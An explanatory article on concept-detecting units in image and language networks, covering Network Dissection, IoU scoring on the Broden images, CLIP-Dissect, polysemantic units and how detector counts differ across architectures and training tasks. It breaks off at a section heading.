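# Comparing the concept-detecting units of trained networks, and how training and fine-tuning change them

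## What a concept-detecting unit is, and why networks are compared by them

A concept-detecting unit is a component inside a trained neural network whose output is high mainly when the input contains one thing that people can name, such as a lamp, a dog or the colour red. These units form, without anyone programming them, while the network learns another task, such as sorting photographs into categories. Two networks that do the task equally well can contain quite different collections of them. Since 2014 researchers have labelled and counted such units to compare networks that differ in design or training data, and to follow what training changes inside a single network.

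### Units, layers and training

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers from the previous layer and passes the sums through a simple fixed function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights but not the architecture (the number, size and connections of the layers), which the designers set. A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given input.

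In a convolutional network, the dominant type in image recognition during the 2010s, a layer slides small filters across the image. Each filter applies the same weights at every location and produces a map of activations, called a channel. Researchers treat the whole channel as one unit because it measures the same pattern everywhere in the image. Most of the early studies are of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. Its first layer has 96 filters, each 11 by 11 pixels. Its fifth convolutional layer, conv5, has 256 channels, each a map of 13 by 13 activations. A pooling step, called pool5, then keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which reduces each map to 6 by 6. The last three layers have no spatial maps and turn the result into a choice among the categories.

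A transformer, the architecture behind current language models and many image models, splits text into words or word fragments and images into square patches. It alternates attention blocks, which move information between these pieces, with MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks, which process each piece separately. Researchers usually look for concept detectors among the neurons of the MLP blocks. Each of these neurons has one activation per piece, much as a convolutional channel has one per location.

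Training from scratch starts with random weights and proceeds in iterations. In each iteration, the network processes a batch of examples, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) used batches of 256 images and trained their baseline AlexNet for 300,000 iterations. A copy of the weights saved during training is called a snapshot, and a series of snapshots lets researchers examine the same unit at different stages. Developers often take a network that has already learned one task (its pre-training) and continue training it on new data. This is called fine-tuning, and it takes fewer iterations than training from scratch.

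### Objects and scenes

This research repeatedly uses two image collections, ImageNet and Places. The part of ImageNet that these networks train on has about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 object classes, many of them animals. Places contains images of scenes. One version, Places205, has 2.4 million images in 205 categories such as bedroom, bookstore and art gallery, and another, Places365, has 1.6 million in 365. Each Places image is labeled only with its scene, so a network trained on a bedroom photograph gets no label for the bed.

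A network trained this way might still need to detect beds. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) argued that objects largely define a scene and can appear almost anywhere in it, so a detector that works at any location is useful. They contrasted this with recognizing a single object, such as a face or a car, whose parts sit in a fixed arrangement. Many ways of dividing such an object into parts serve recognition equally well, so there is no strong reason for a network to settle on the parts that have names.

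To check the argument, they started with a scene that the network classified correctly and removed one labelled object at a time, always the one whose removal lowered the correct category's score least, until the network got the scene wrong. The remaining image approximates the minimum that the network needs. In bedrooms, the bed remained in 87% of cases, compared with 28% for walls and 21% for windows. In bookstores, the bookcase remained in 96% of cases.

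### The first count of object detectors

That experiment tested the network as a whole. To find out whether single units detected objects, Zhou and colleagues compared two copies of the AlexNet architecture, one trained on ImageNet and one on Places205. They ran about 200,000 images through both, half of them scenes and half objects, and collected the images that activated each unit most. To locate the part of an image that affected a unit's activation, they covered a small patch at each of about 5,000 positions and recorded how much the activation changed. For units in pool5, these regions were about 70 pixels wide, although the architecture allows up to 195.

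Online workers then saw the top 60 image regions for each unit. They named the common theme in their own words, marked the images that did not fit, and assigned the theme to one of six groups, ranging from simple elements and colours to whole scenes. A unit's precision is the share of images that fit the theme. A unit labelled "lamps" scored 84%, and one labelled "pool table" scored 70%. About 60% of the units in each layer scored above 75%, the cut-off for the comparison that followed.

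Both networks had mostly colour and simple-pattern units in the early layers and more object and scene units in the later ones. Only the ImageNet network was trained with object labels, but the Places network had a larger share of object units in its later layers. ImageNet training produced more units for object parts.

Sources differ on how many pool5 units detect objects. In the paper, Zhou and colleagues report that 115 of the Places network's 256 units do not detect objects, which leaves 141 that do. Zhou's later slides, *Understand and Leverage the Internal Representations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give 151 for the Places network and 59 for the ImageNet network. The paper gives no total for ImageNet, and neither document explains the difference between the two Places figures. On either Places figure, the Places network has more than twice as many object detectors as the ImageNet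 network. "Object" is a loose term here, since the Places list includes grass, sky and water, and the ImageNet list includes wheels, heads and legs.

The Places network had 15 units for buildings, nine for people and six for lamps, each tuned to a different type of lamp. The ImageNet network had 15 for dogs. Across object classes, the number of Places units correlated more strongly with how often an object is the best single clue to a scene category (0.84) than with how common the object is in scene photographs (0.54). These are correlations within one network, but they fit the idea that the concepts a network detects depend on what its task requires it to tell apart.

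Later work challenged the word "detector". Sixty images are a small sample, and a unit can have lamps in 50 of its top 60 while its activation stays low for most other lamps. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) recorded AlexNet's activations for more than 700,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs and computed hit rates and false-alarm rates. The most selective units missed many members of their class, responded to many non-members, or both, and Gale and colleagues concluded that such networks learn no object detectors in their hidden layers. The AlexNet test was hard because it scored units against single ImageNet classes, so a unit for dogs in general would be charged with false alarms for every breed but one. Their criticism that the units are imprecise still holds. In most later research, a concept detector is a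 unit whose strong activations match one concept better than a stated threshold, though it may be a poor classifier on its own. Network Dissection, the automatic method that replaced human labelling in 2017, sets its threshold on the overlap between a unit's active regions and regions that people have labelled.

### Units with several meanings

Many units do not fit any single label. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, described a unit in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They generated images that strongly activate the unit and found whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no visual property common to all three. Units that respond to unrelated things are called polysemantic. Language models have them too. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, reported a neuron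 that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

One concept can also be spread across many units. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a unit dedicated to detecting cars, which responds to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the car signal is spread over several units that mainly detect dogs. They called this superposition and proposed a geometric explanation. A layer of *n* units can have only *n* directions at exact right angles, but exponentially many that are almost at right angles. If cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can distinguish them by the overall pattern of activation, so the network can represent more concepts than it has units.

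Superposition is probably not the only reason a neuron can have more than one meaning. Bricken and colleagues considered a model with a single on/off neuron and four equally common contexts that never coincide, each followed by a different word. If the neuron is on for only the first context, the model predicts the next word correctly a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three words. Its average loss, the error that training minimises, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron is on for the first two contexts, the model always has to guess between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even though nothing is in superposition.

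*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes most neurons in modern transformers as polysemantic, with single-concept neurons alongside them in the same layer. This is a serious limitation for counting detectors. If a layer has no unit for cars, the network may still represent cars across several units, and the count will miss it.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to recover such spread-out concepts. It rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Bricken and colleagues applied one to a small transformer with 512 MLP neurons and obtained a dictionary of 4,096 features. Each feature is a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of values across all 512 neurons. The autoencoder approximates the activations *x* as *b* + *f*₁(*x*)*d*₁ + *f*₂(*x*)*d*₂ + …, where *b* is a constant, *d*₁ is the direction of the first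 feature, and *f*₁(*x*) is the strength of that feature in the present input. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and the total of the strengths, which pushes most strengths to zero for any one input. Many of the resulting features had a single recognisable subject, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. When the reconstruction replaced the real activations, the model kept 79% of the layer's improvement in prediction. The number of features depends partly on the size of the dictionary. With 512 entries, there was one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, and with 4,096 there were three. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) found that different concepts shared fewer of their most active units in the autoencoder than in the original model, but that some polysemantic units remained. The method also works on image models, as in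 *ESSI* (2026).

### Two questions that accuracy does not answer

Researchers compare networks by their detectors to answer two questions. The first is which networks detect a wider range of concepts. This is usually measured by the number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts that have at least one detector in a layer. The second is when this range of concepts forms during training and how it changes when the training data change.

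Accuracy, which every developer measures, is not a good proxy for the concepts a network's units detect. It can't be compared across tasks. The ImageNet network of 2014 was right 57.4% of the time among 1,000 objects and the Places network 50.0% among 205 scenes, and neither figure predicts which network has more object detectors. Even within one task, the number of detectors can change greatly while accuracy stays the same. Zhou, Bau and colleagues showed this by applying a random rotation to the 256 channels of conv5 in an AlexNet trained on Places, which replaces each channel with a mixture of all of them. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%, even though a rotation loses no information and the network gives exactly the same answers as before if the following layers first reverse it.

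The same team also tested whether a network could learn from the mixed channels without that correction. They froze the layers up to pool5 and retrained the final layers on Places365, and accuracy reached 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it. Random mixtures of channels match fewer concepts than the original channels do, so some directions in a layer are more meaningful than others, at least in this network.

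Accuracy alone also doesn't show which units keep their old concepts and which acquire new ones when a network is trained on a second dataset. For example, a network that starts from ImageNet and continues on Places ends up almost as accurate as one trained on Places from the beginning.

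## Scoring units against labelled images

In the 2014 study, workers looked at 60 image regions for every unit. That was feasible for AlexNet, whose last convolutional layer has 256 channels, but the corresponding layer of ResNet-152, a much deeper image classifier, has 2,048. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated the labelling. It used images whose contents were already outlined and named, and a program compared the regions where a unit is active with the regions that show each concept. Networks can be compared with one another because the method uses the same images, concepts and thresholds for all of them.

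### The Broden images

Bau and colleagues built their image set, Broden (Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset), by merging five existing collections. *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) reports that it contains 63,305 images. Its labels cover 1,197 concepts in six categories.

| Category | Concepts | Average number of images per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 468 | 38 |
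| Objects | 584 | 491 |
| Parts | 234 | 854 |
| Materials | 32 | 1,703 |
| Textures | 47 | 140 |
| Colours | 11 | 59,250 |

The rows add up to 1,376 rather than 1,197. Bau and colleagues do not explain the difference, but some words may name both a scene and an object.

Most labels apply to individual pixels, while scene and texture labels cover a whole image. A program gave every pixel one of eleven colour names. A pixel can have several labels. For example, a black pixel in a region that one of the source collections calls "left front cat leg" counts as cat, leg and black. To combine the collections, Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, dropped position words such as "left", and excluded 29 synonyms that were too general, such as "machine" for a car. They kept only concepts with at least ten images.

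### From activations to a label

The procedure first runs all the Broden images through the network and records the unit's activation at every location. A unit in AlexNet's conv5 has a 13 by 13 map, so this gives about 10.7 million values. The unit's activation threshold *T* is the level that 0.5% of these values, or about 53,000, exceed. Each unit has its own *T* because some units produce much larger values than others. Every unit therefore counts as active at 0.5% of locations, even if it responds to nothing in particular.

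The activation map is far coarser than the label map, so the next step is to enlarge it to the same size. Each original value is placed at the centre of its receptive field, the part of the image that can affect it, and bilinear interpolation fills in the other points with weighted averages of the nearest original values. The unit's mask for image *x*, *M*(*x*), is the set of pixels where the enlarged map is at least *T*.

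If *L*(*x*) is the region that shows a given concept, the unit's score for that concept is

IoU = Σ |*M*(*x*) ∩ *L*(*x*)| / Σ |*M*(*x*) ∪ *L*(*x*)|

where |·| is a number of pixels. The numerator adds up the pixels that lie in both regions, and the denominator adds up those that lie in at least one. Both sums run over the whole dataset before the division, so an image with a large lamp affects the score for lamps more than an image with a small one. Some of the source collections have no labels of certain kinds, such as materials. The sums therefore include only images with at least one label from the same category as the concept.

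Suppose lamps cover 10,000 pixels in these images, a unit is active on 6,000 pixels, and 1,200 pixels are in both groups. Together the two regions cover 10,000 + 6,000 − 1,200 = 14,800 pixels, so the IoU is 1,200/14,800, or 0.081. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector if its IoU is above 0.04, so this unit is a lamp detector unless another concept scores higher.

The cut-off is lenient. In this example, the unit passes even though only a fifth of its active pixels lie on lamps and it is inactive on 88% of the lamp pixels. Even 620 shared pixels would have been enough. The match is still far better than chance. If the 6,000 active pixels are 0.5% of the total, the images contain 1.2 million pixels, and a randomly placed mask of this size would cover about 50 lamp pixels.

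Many units pass the cut-off for several concepts, and the program keeps only the concept with the highest IoU for each unit. Finally, it counts the different labels in the layer. A layer with ten dog units and one lamp unit has eleven detectors but only two unique detectors. For scale, the units Bau and colleagues chose to show on their project page have IoUs between 0.058 and 0.293. These units detect houses, dogs, trains, plants and airplanes in three networks.

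### How the thresholds affect the labels

A lower IoU cut-off gives every network more detectors, but Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off does not change how the networks rank.

The 0.5% activation level limits which concepts a unit can match. The IoU of two regions cannot exceed the smaller area divided by the larger. If a concept covers 10% of the image area and the mask covers 0.5%, the highest possible IoU is 0.05, even when every active pixel lies on the concept. No unit can reach 0.04 for a concept that covers more than 12.5% of the area. The same is true for a concept that covers less than 0.02%, because most of the mask would have to lie outside it.

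These limits are approximate for two reasons. First, the 0.5% is a share of locations on the coarse map, and interpolation can change the share of pixels above the threshold. Second, it is measured over all of Broden, while the IoU for a texture uses only images with texture labels, where a texture unit may be active on much more than 0.5% of the area. The second reason makes little difference for colours, since nearly every image has colour labels. The eleven colour names divide up all the pixels, so an average colour covers about 9% of them and its IoU can reach only about 0.055.

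Zhou and colleagues varied the activation threshold for AlexNet's conv5 units between the top 0.25% and the top 4%. At looser thresholds, more units received general labels such as colours and textures, and at thresholds tighter than 0.5%, fewer objects appeared among the labels. For example, one unit responds to paintings and another to horses, but at a loose threshold the best label for both is brown. Zhou and colleagues prefer 0.5% because it brings out the specific concept. Some of the shift probably comes from the ceiling on the score, which for a concept covering 10% of the area rises from 0.05 to 0.4 when the mask grows from 0.5% to 4%. At all of these thresholds, a label describes only a unit's strongest activations.

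### Whether people accept the labels

Bau and colleagues tested Network Dissection's labels on the AlexNet trained on Places205. For each unit, online workers saw 15 images with the most strongly activating regions highlighted and decided whether a word or phrase described most of those regions. The phrases were either these labels or descriptions people had written for the 2014 study. The comparison covers only units for which raters had accepted the human description as valid.

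| Layer | Units with a valid human description | Human descriptions accepted in a second rating | Network Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The labels are thus fairly good in the last convolutional layer and poor in the first. The 71% at conv5 falls to about 54% if units that people could not describe are included. Bau and colleagues attribute the weak result at conv1 to Broden's vocabulary, which has too few words for the simple patterns that early units detect. Zhou and colleagues' results for conv5 are consistent with this explanation, since raters accepted 75% of the object labels and 86% of the scene labels, but only 39% of the texture labels. Some disagreements are between two descriptions of the same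 pattern. For example, people described one conv4 unit as "horizontal lines", but its label was "crosswalk".

This test uses only images that activate the unit strongly, so it cannot show whether a label also fits images that do not. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the problem with pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit that is active only for the dogs and the cat. The right label is "pet", but if raters see only the three pictures that activate the unit, "animal" does just as well. The opposite measure, the share of a concept's pictures that activate the unit, cannot separate "pet" from "dog", because both score 100%. IoU separates all three labels, with scores of 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

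Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two tests for scoring methods. One makes the concept too narrow by removing half of its labels at random, and the other makes it too broad by adding labels. A sound score should fall in both cases. Of 18 scores in use or in the statistical literature, only five passed both tests, including IoU. Rating only the top images failed. The tests are a minimum requirement and do not address the ceiling that a fixed mask size creates. They suggest that IoU is a stricter measure of a label than the human ratings that Bau and colleagues used to validate it.

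### Comparing units with random mixtures of units

Even accurate labels for units would mean little if any other direction in a layer's activation space matched concepts just as well. Each unit is one direction in that space, and a weighted sum of units is another. Earlier work had found no difference in interpretability between single units and random sums of units. If that were right, replacing the units with random mixtures would change which concepts appear but leave their number about the same. Bau and colleagues compared this hypothesis with another, that training aligns concepts with individual units and most other directions match no concept.

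In their test, randomly rotating the output of AlexNet's conv5 cut the number of unique detectors by 80%. To make the rotation, they filled a 256 by 256 matrix with normally distributed random numbers and adjusted it so that its columns were perpendicular and of length one. Multiplying the layer's output at one location, *f*(*x*), by this matrix, *Q*, gives a mixture of the original units' outputs, *Q f*(*x*). Partial rotations had smaller effects, which grew with the degree of rotation. Zhou and colleagues later repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on Places365 and the other on ImageNet. The number of detectors fell in both, and by more in the Places network, which started with more.

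Multiplying the rotated activations *r* = *Q f*(*x*) by *Q*ᵀ exactly reverses the mixing, so if *g* is the rest of the network, *g*(*Q*ᵀ*r*) = *g*(*f*(*x*)). The retraining test showed that the later layers can also learn to use the rotated activations without this correction.

The result fits the second hypothesis, at least for these AlexNets. A fifth of the count remained after rotation, which gives a rough idea of how many matches arise without any special alignment. The experiment also showed that judging by top images can mislead. Some mixtures, including one for heads, had top images that looked consistent but a lower IoU over the whole dataset than the best single unit.

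Random mixtures are a weak baseline, and other directions might match concepts better than the units do. In *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023) looked for such directions by learning a rotation of the units, without concept labels, so that each image location strongly activates only a few directions. They then labelled the directions with Broden. To avoid relying on one IoU cut-off, they counted unique detectors at every cut-off from 0 to 1 and measured the area under the resulting curve. In a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, the learned directions scored clearly higher than the units. In a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, the directions and units scored about the same, and the directions scored higher only when repeated concepts were also counted.

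Doumanoglou and colleagues used learned activation thresholds for their directions but the fixed 0.5% level for the units, so part of the gain may come from the difference in thresholds. Still, the result is a reason to treat the number of unit detectors as a measure of how well concepts align with units rather than as a count of the concepts in the layer.

### Limits of the count

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the number of unique detectors may favour large networks. A layer of 2,048 units has more chances to match a new concept than a layer of 256. Dividing the count by the number of units creates the opposite bias, because a second dog detector then lowers the score. Zhou and colleagues report both figures but rely on the count because they want to measure how many different concepts a layer covers.

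They also acknowledge that Network Dissection misses concepts that several units represent jointly. Net2Vec, which Fong and Vedaldi published in 2018, addresses this by learning a weight for each channel and scoring the weighted combination. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions in Vision DNN Feature Spaces* (2023) uses as a baseline a version with only 16 non-zero weights, the number that Fong and Vedaldi recommend for objects. For a concept spread over 16 channels, Network Dissection can report only the best single channel, which may fall below the cut-off.

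A smaller error occurs when a unit responds to something away from the centre of its receptive field. Its enlarged map is then a few pixels out of line with the labels, which matters most for small objects.

The vocabulary is a more serious constraint. A unit that responds to the corners of rooms gets no suitable label, because Broden has no such concept. A unit for the legs of wooden stools might overlap too little with "chair" to pass the cut-off, although it is more selective than many units that do pass. A unit with a low score may therefore still have a clear meaning, and the count of concept-detecting units will be too low for a network whose task involves concepts outside Broden. The choice of images also matters. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, found that different probe datasets led to very different concept explanations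 of the same model.

One way to extend the vocabulary is to label the images with a segmentation model, a network that outlines and names their contents. Bau and colleagues did this in a 2020 version of Network Dissection, but they could only use concepts from the segmentation model's training data. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) uses newer segmentation models that let the user choose the concepts. These models still outline regions, so units can still be scored by IoU.

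### CLIP-Dissect

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) does not use the regions. It relies on CLIP, a model with an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers. CLIP's training makes the lists for an image and its own caption similar, and those for an image and other captions dissimilar. The trained model can then estimate how well any word fits any image.

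CLIP-Dissect needs a set of images, which can be unlabelled, and a list of words, by default the 20,000 most common in English. It measures how well each word fits each image by taking the dot product of their CLIP embeddings. It then runs the same images through the network under study and records the average of each unit's activation map for each image. A unit's label is the word that best fits the images that activate it.

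The measure of fit matters a great deal. Oikarinen and Weng tried cosine similarity between a unit's activations and a word's column in the table, but it gave too much weight to images that barely activate the unit. They settled on a score called SoftWPMI (soft weighted pointwise mutual information). For a unit and a word *t*, it is

score = Σ log[1 + *w*(*x*)(*p*(*t*|*x*) − 1)] − λ log *p*(*t*)

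Here *p*(*t*|*x*) is the probability that CLIP assigns to the word *t* for image *x*, out of all the words on the list. The weight *w*(*x*) is the probability that the image belongs to the set representing the unit's concept. It falls linearly from 0.998 for the most strongly activating image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for all others. The first term is therefore high when the word fits the unit's top 100 images.

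The expression in square brackets averages two cases. With probability *w*, the image belongs to the set and contributes *p*(*t*|*x*). Otherwise it contributes 1, which leaves the product unchanged. If every top image were certain to belong to the set, a single image with *p*(*t*|*x*) near zero would rule the word out. With these weights, the bracket is at least 0.002 for the first image and 0.03 for the hundredth, so a few poor matches don't necessarily rule it out.

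The second term penalises words that would suit almost any unit. Oikarinen and Weng estimate *p*(*t*) by averaging the same product over all units in the layer. They set λ to 1, so a word scores zero when it fits this unit's images only as well as it fits those of the layer's units on average.

CLIP-Dissect tested its labels on the output layer, where each unit stands for a known category. In a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, 267 of the 365 output units have category names that also appear in Broden. Using Broden's images and concepts, CLIP-Dissect gave the exact name for 58% of these 267 units and Network Dissection for 44%, although only Network Dissection used the pixel labels. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with the 1,000 category names as the word list, CLIP-Dissect was right for 95% of the units, compared with only 16% when it used cosine similarity to match units to words. It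 labelled five layers of this network in under four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours.

Output units are an easy case because they have names by design. For hidden units, Oikarinen and Weng asked online workers to rate how well each label matched the ten images that activated the unit most strongly. The labels averaged 3.57 out of 5, against 2.61 for random words. Such ratings cannot detect labels that are too broad. Looking beyond the top ten images, Oikarinen and Weng found that labels usually matched the top 0.1% of images, but many images in the top 1% and 5% were only loosely related to the labels.

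Because CLIP-Dissect does not use regions, it has trouble separating a pattern from the objects that usually have it. It gave the label "zebra" to an early unit that probably detects stripes, and "underwater" to another that probably detects blue. It also depends on what CLIP has learned, and Oikarinen and Weng warn that it may fail for specialised subjects such as astronomical images. But it can find concepts that are absent from the probe images. Using photographs that included no dogs, it gave the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog units in ResNet-50's output layer, which is impossible with IoU.

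Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, compared Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect on hidden units over the full range of activations. They measured the correlation between each unit's activation and the presence of its labelled concept across ImageNet's validation images, using a second image-text model, SigLIP, to determine whether the concept was present. In the last block of a ResNet-50, the average correlation was 0.12 for Network Dissection and 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect. In a late layer of a vision transformer, the averages were 0.03 and 0.18, respectively.

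Several features of this comparison favoured CLIP-Dissect. Both networks were trained on ImageNet to distinguish many animal species that Broden lacks. The transformer activations had no spatial map for Network Dissection to use. The scores also came from an image-text model, which may rate labels higher when they were produced by another such model. Human raters later confirmed the order of the leading methods, with CLIP-Dissect second, but Network Dissection had scored too low to be among the five they rated. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection might do better on early layers or on networks trained on Places. The best method, which fits its labels to the whole range of activations, scored only 0.24 and 0.30 with one concept per unit, so a single word leaves most of a typical unit's behaviour unexplained.

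CLIP-Dissect gives every unit its best-matching word, so counting detectors again requires a cut-off. Oikarinen and Weng proposed a score of 0.16, above which their raters judged labels to be right about 75% of the time. By that standard, 70% of the units they labelled in the Places ResNet-18 and 78% in the ImageNet ResNet-50 are interpretable. However, scores depend on the images and the word list, so the same cut-off can be strict in one study and lenient in another. Dorszewski and colleagues instead use each layer's mean score as the cut-off. In their vision transformers, this leaves a similar number of labelled units in every layer, between about 310 and 330 of 768, so the comparison depends on how many different words those units receive.

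## Counting concept detectors across architectures and training tasks

Bau and colleagues used Network Dissection to compare networks that differ in architecture, training task or a single training setting. They counted the unique detectors in each network's last convolutional layer, where concept detectors are most common. Zhou and colleagues later added to the comparison a fifth architecture, two more networks trained without human labels, and a network trained to write captions.

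### Five architectures

All five architectures are convolutional, but the newer ones are much deeper. AlexNet has eight layers, VGG-16 has 16, GoogLeNet has 22, and ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161 each have more than 150. ResNet-152 has the most unique detectors, followed by DenseNet-161, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that depth helps because later layers can combine simple patterns into more complex ones. In the four architectures they examined layer by layer, object and scene detectors became more common in later layers. But depth doesn't fully explain the ranking of architectures. GoogLeNet is deeper than VGG-16 but has fewer unique detectors, and DenseNet-161 is deeper than ResNet-152 but also has fewer. Accuracy doesn't explain the ranking either. In a 2017 talk, Bau and colleagues listed an error rate of 7.8% for GoogLeNet and 8.5% for VGG, yet VGG has more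 unique detectors. The architectures also differ in layer width and in how their layers connect, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one property.

A network with more detectors does not always have better ones. On their project page, Bau and colleagues show two train detectors from each of three networks trained on Places365. The two in ResNet-152 have IoUs of 0.293 and 0.255, compared with 0.145 and 0.143 in GoogLeNet and 0.126 and 0.058 in VGG-16. But for dogs, the better detector of each pair has almost the same IoU in all three networks, between 0.203 and 0.216. Within ResNet-152, Zhou and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.08) between the number of units that detect an object and the average IoU of those units. Some good detectors also respond to a second concept. One GoogLeNet unit detects airplanes with an IoU of 0.144 but also responds to white ellipsoids.

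### Counts, ratios and the width of a layer

Dividing the number of unique detectors by the number of units in the layer changes the ranking and puts VGG-16 first. Layers with more units need more unique detectors to reach the same ratio. *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, a results page from the team's laboratory, MIT CSAIL, describes an AlexNet trained on Places205 for 2.4 million iterations. This network has 61 unique detectors among 256 units, a ratio of 0.24. To match it, VGG-16 would need 122 unique detectors among the 512 units in its last convolutional layer, and ResNet-152 would need 488 among 2,048, or 41% of all the concepts in Broden. A ResNet-152 with 300 unique detectors would cover almost five times as many concepts as this AlexNet and still have a lower ratio, about 0.15.

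The plain count of unique detectors may favour wide layers, and an experiment with AlexNet gives some idea of how much. Bau and colleagues tripled conv5 from 256 to 768 units. They also removed the fully connected layers after it and instead averaged each channel over the whole image before classification. After training on Places365, this network was about half a percentage point less accurate than the standard AlexNet but had many more unique detectors. Widening conv5 further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few more. Zhou and colleagues then tripled conv2, conv3 and conv4 as well, and the earlier layers gained unique detectors too, again with little change in accuracy.

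If extra units matched concepts mainly by chance, the count should have kept rising between 768 and 2,048 units, but it leveled off. The width of its last layer is therefore probably not the only reason ResNet-152 leads. The plateau also illustrates the problem with the ratio, which falls by more than 60% if a layer grows from 768 to 2,048 units but covers the same number of concepts.

Bau and colleagues offer two explanations for the plateau. AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or more concepts may not help it classify scenes. The initial rise is harder to interpret because two things changed at once. The wide network also computes each category's score as a weighted sum of the channel averages, and this direct link between channels and categories might itself encourage channels to specialise.

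### Scene labels and object labels

Networks trained on Places have more unique detectors than networks trained on ImageNet. On the project page, the order from most to fewest is Places365, Places205, ImageNet. Bau and colleagues repeat the 2014 study's argument that a scene consists of many objects, so a network that classifies scenes benefits from detecting them. The amount of data does not explain the order, because Places365 has fewer images than Places205. The number of categories does not explain it either, because ImageNet has the most, with 1,000, and comes last.

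Part of the gap may come from the vocabulary, though. Broden takes many of its labels from collections of scene images, and 468 of its labels are scenes. ImageNet has many dog breeds, which Broden combines under "dog", so 15 units for different kinds of dog in an ImageNet network would add only one to the count of unique detectors.

The 2014 comparison is a partial check on this, because the workers described units in their own words. It also found more than twice as many object detectors in the Places network, so the direction of the result doesn't depend on Broden, at least for AlexNet. However, the 2014 figures count units rather than different concepts. It is unknown how much of the gap in unique detectors would remain with a vocabulary that suited ImageNet.

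### Twelve networks trained without human labels

In self-supervised training, the right answers come from the data itself. Zhou and colleagues examined twelve networks trained this way. The training tasks included solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, filling in a missing region, predicting the sound that accompanied a video frame, adding colour to greyscale photographs, putting video frames in order, and tracking things through a video. Eleven networks used AlexNet or a close variant, and one used VGG.

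These networks have many texture detectors but few object detectors. The number of unique detectors varies widely among them, but none has nearly as many as the networks trained on ImageNet or Places. The MIT CSAIL results pages give exact counts for the sound network and for "moving" and "egomotion", two networks that learned from camera motion.

| Network | Detectors among 256 units | Unique detectors | Object detectors | Different objects |
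|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 48 | 21 | 7 | 5 |
| Moving | 60 | 16 | 9 | 4 |
| Egomotion | 37 | 13 | 2 | 1 |

The AlexNet trained on Places205 has 99 detectors for 61 concepts. Another AlexNet, trained on Places365, has 81 object detectors for 40 different objects, according to the 2017 talk.

The few object detectors in the self-supervised networks mostly respond to large, fairly uniform regions. Five of the nine object detectors in the moving network detect sky, as do both in the egomotion network. The sound network differs slightly, with two object detectors for cars and two part detectors for heads. Most of the remaining units respond to textures, many of them to the same texture. At least ten units in the moving network are labeled "lined", and nine in the egomotion network are labeled "veined". This repetition is why the moving network has more detectors than the sound network but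 fewer unique ones.

### Whether the task explains the detectors

Bau and colleagues propose that units come to represent the concepts a network needs for its task. They point out that a network trained to match images with sounds may benefit from recognising people and cars, because these make noise. They suggest that recognising textures may be enough for adding colour or tracking.

The idea is plausible, but these examples are weak evidence for it because the explanations came after the results. Recognising objects would also help a network add colour, since a network that recognises a lemon can guess that it is yellow. The same hypothesis could therefore have explained finding many object detectors in the colorization network.

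The colorization network has almost no colour detectors. Bau and colleagues mention that it receives only greyscale images, and this alone may be the reason. A unit can't distinguish red from green if both reach the network as the same shade of grey. But the task requires the network to predict colours, so one could equally have expected units that represent the colour a region should have. The result shows that a network's input limits its detectors, but not that the task selects them.

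Captioning is a better test of the hypothesis, which predicts object detectors here because captions usually name the objects in a picture. Zhou and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch, together with a network that writes sentences, on photographs with five human captions each. Many object detectors formed in the ResNet's last convolutional layer. This supports the hypothesis and shows that object detectors can form without category labels. But the comparison with the self-supervised networks isn't controlled, since those mostly use AlexNet and learned from other images.

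Several of the self-supervised networks learned from video and others from photographs, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the training task from that of the training images. The strongest evidence for the hypothesis is still the 2014 finding that the Places network has more units for objects that are good clues to a scene. The results support the view that the task influences the detectors, but the presence of a detector doesn't show that the task requires its concept.

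### Changing one training setting

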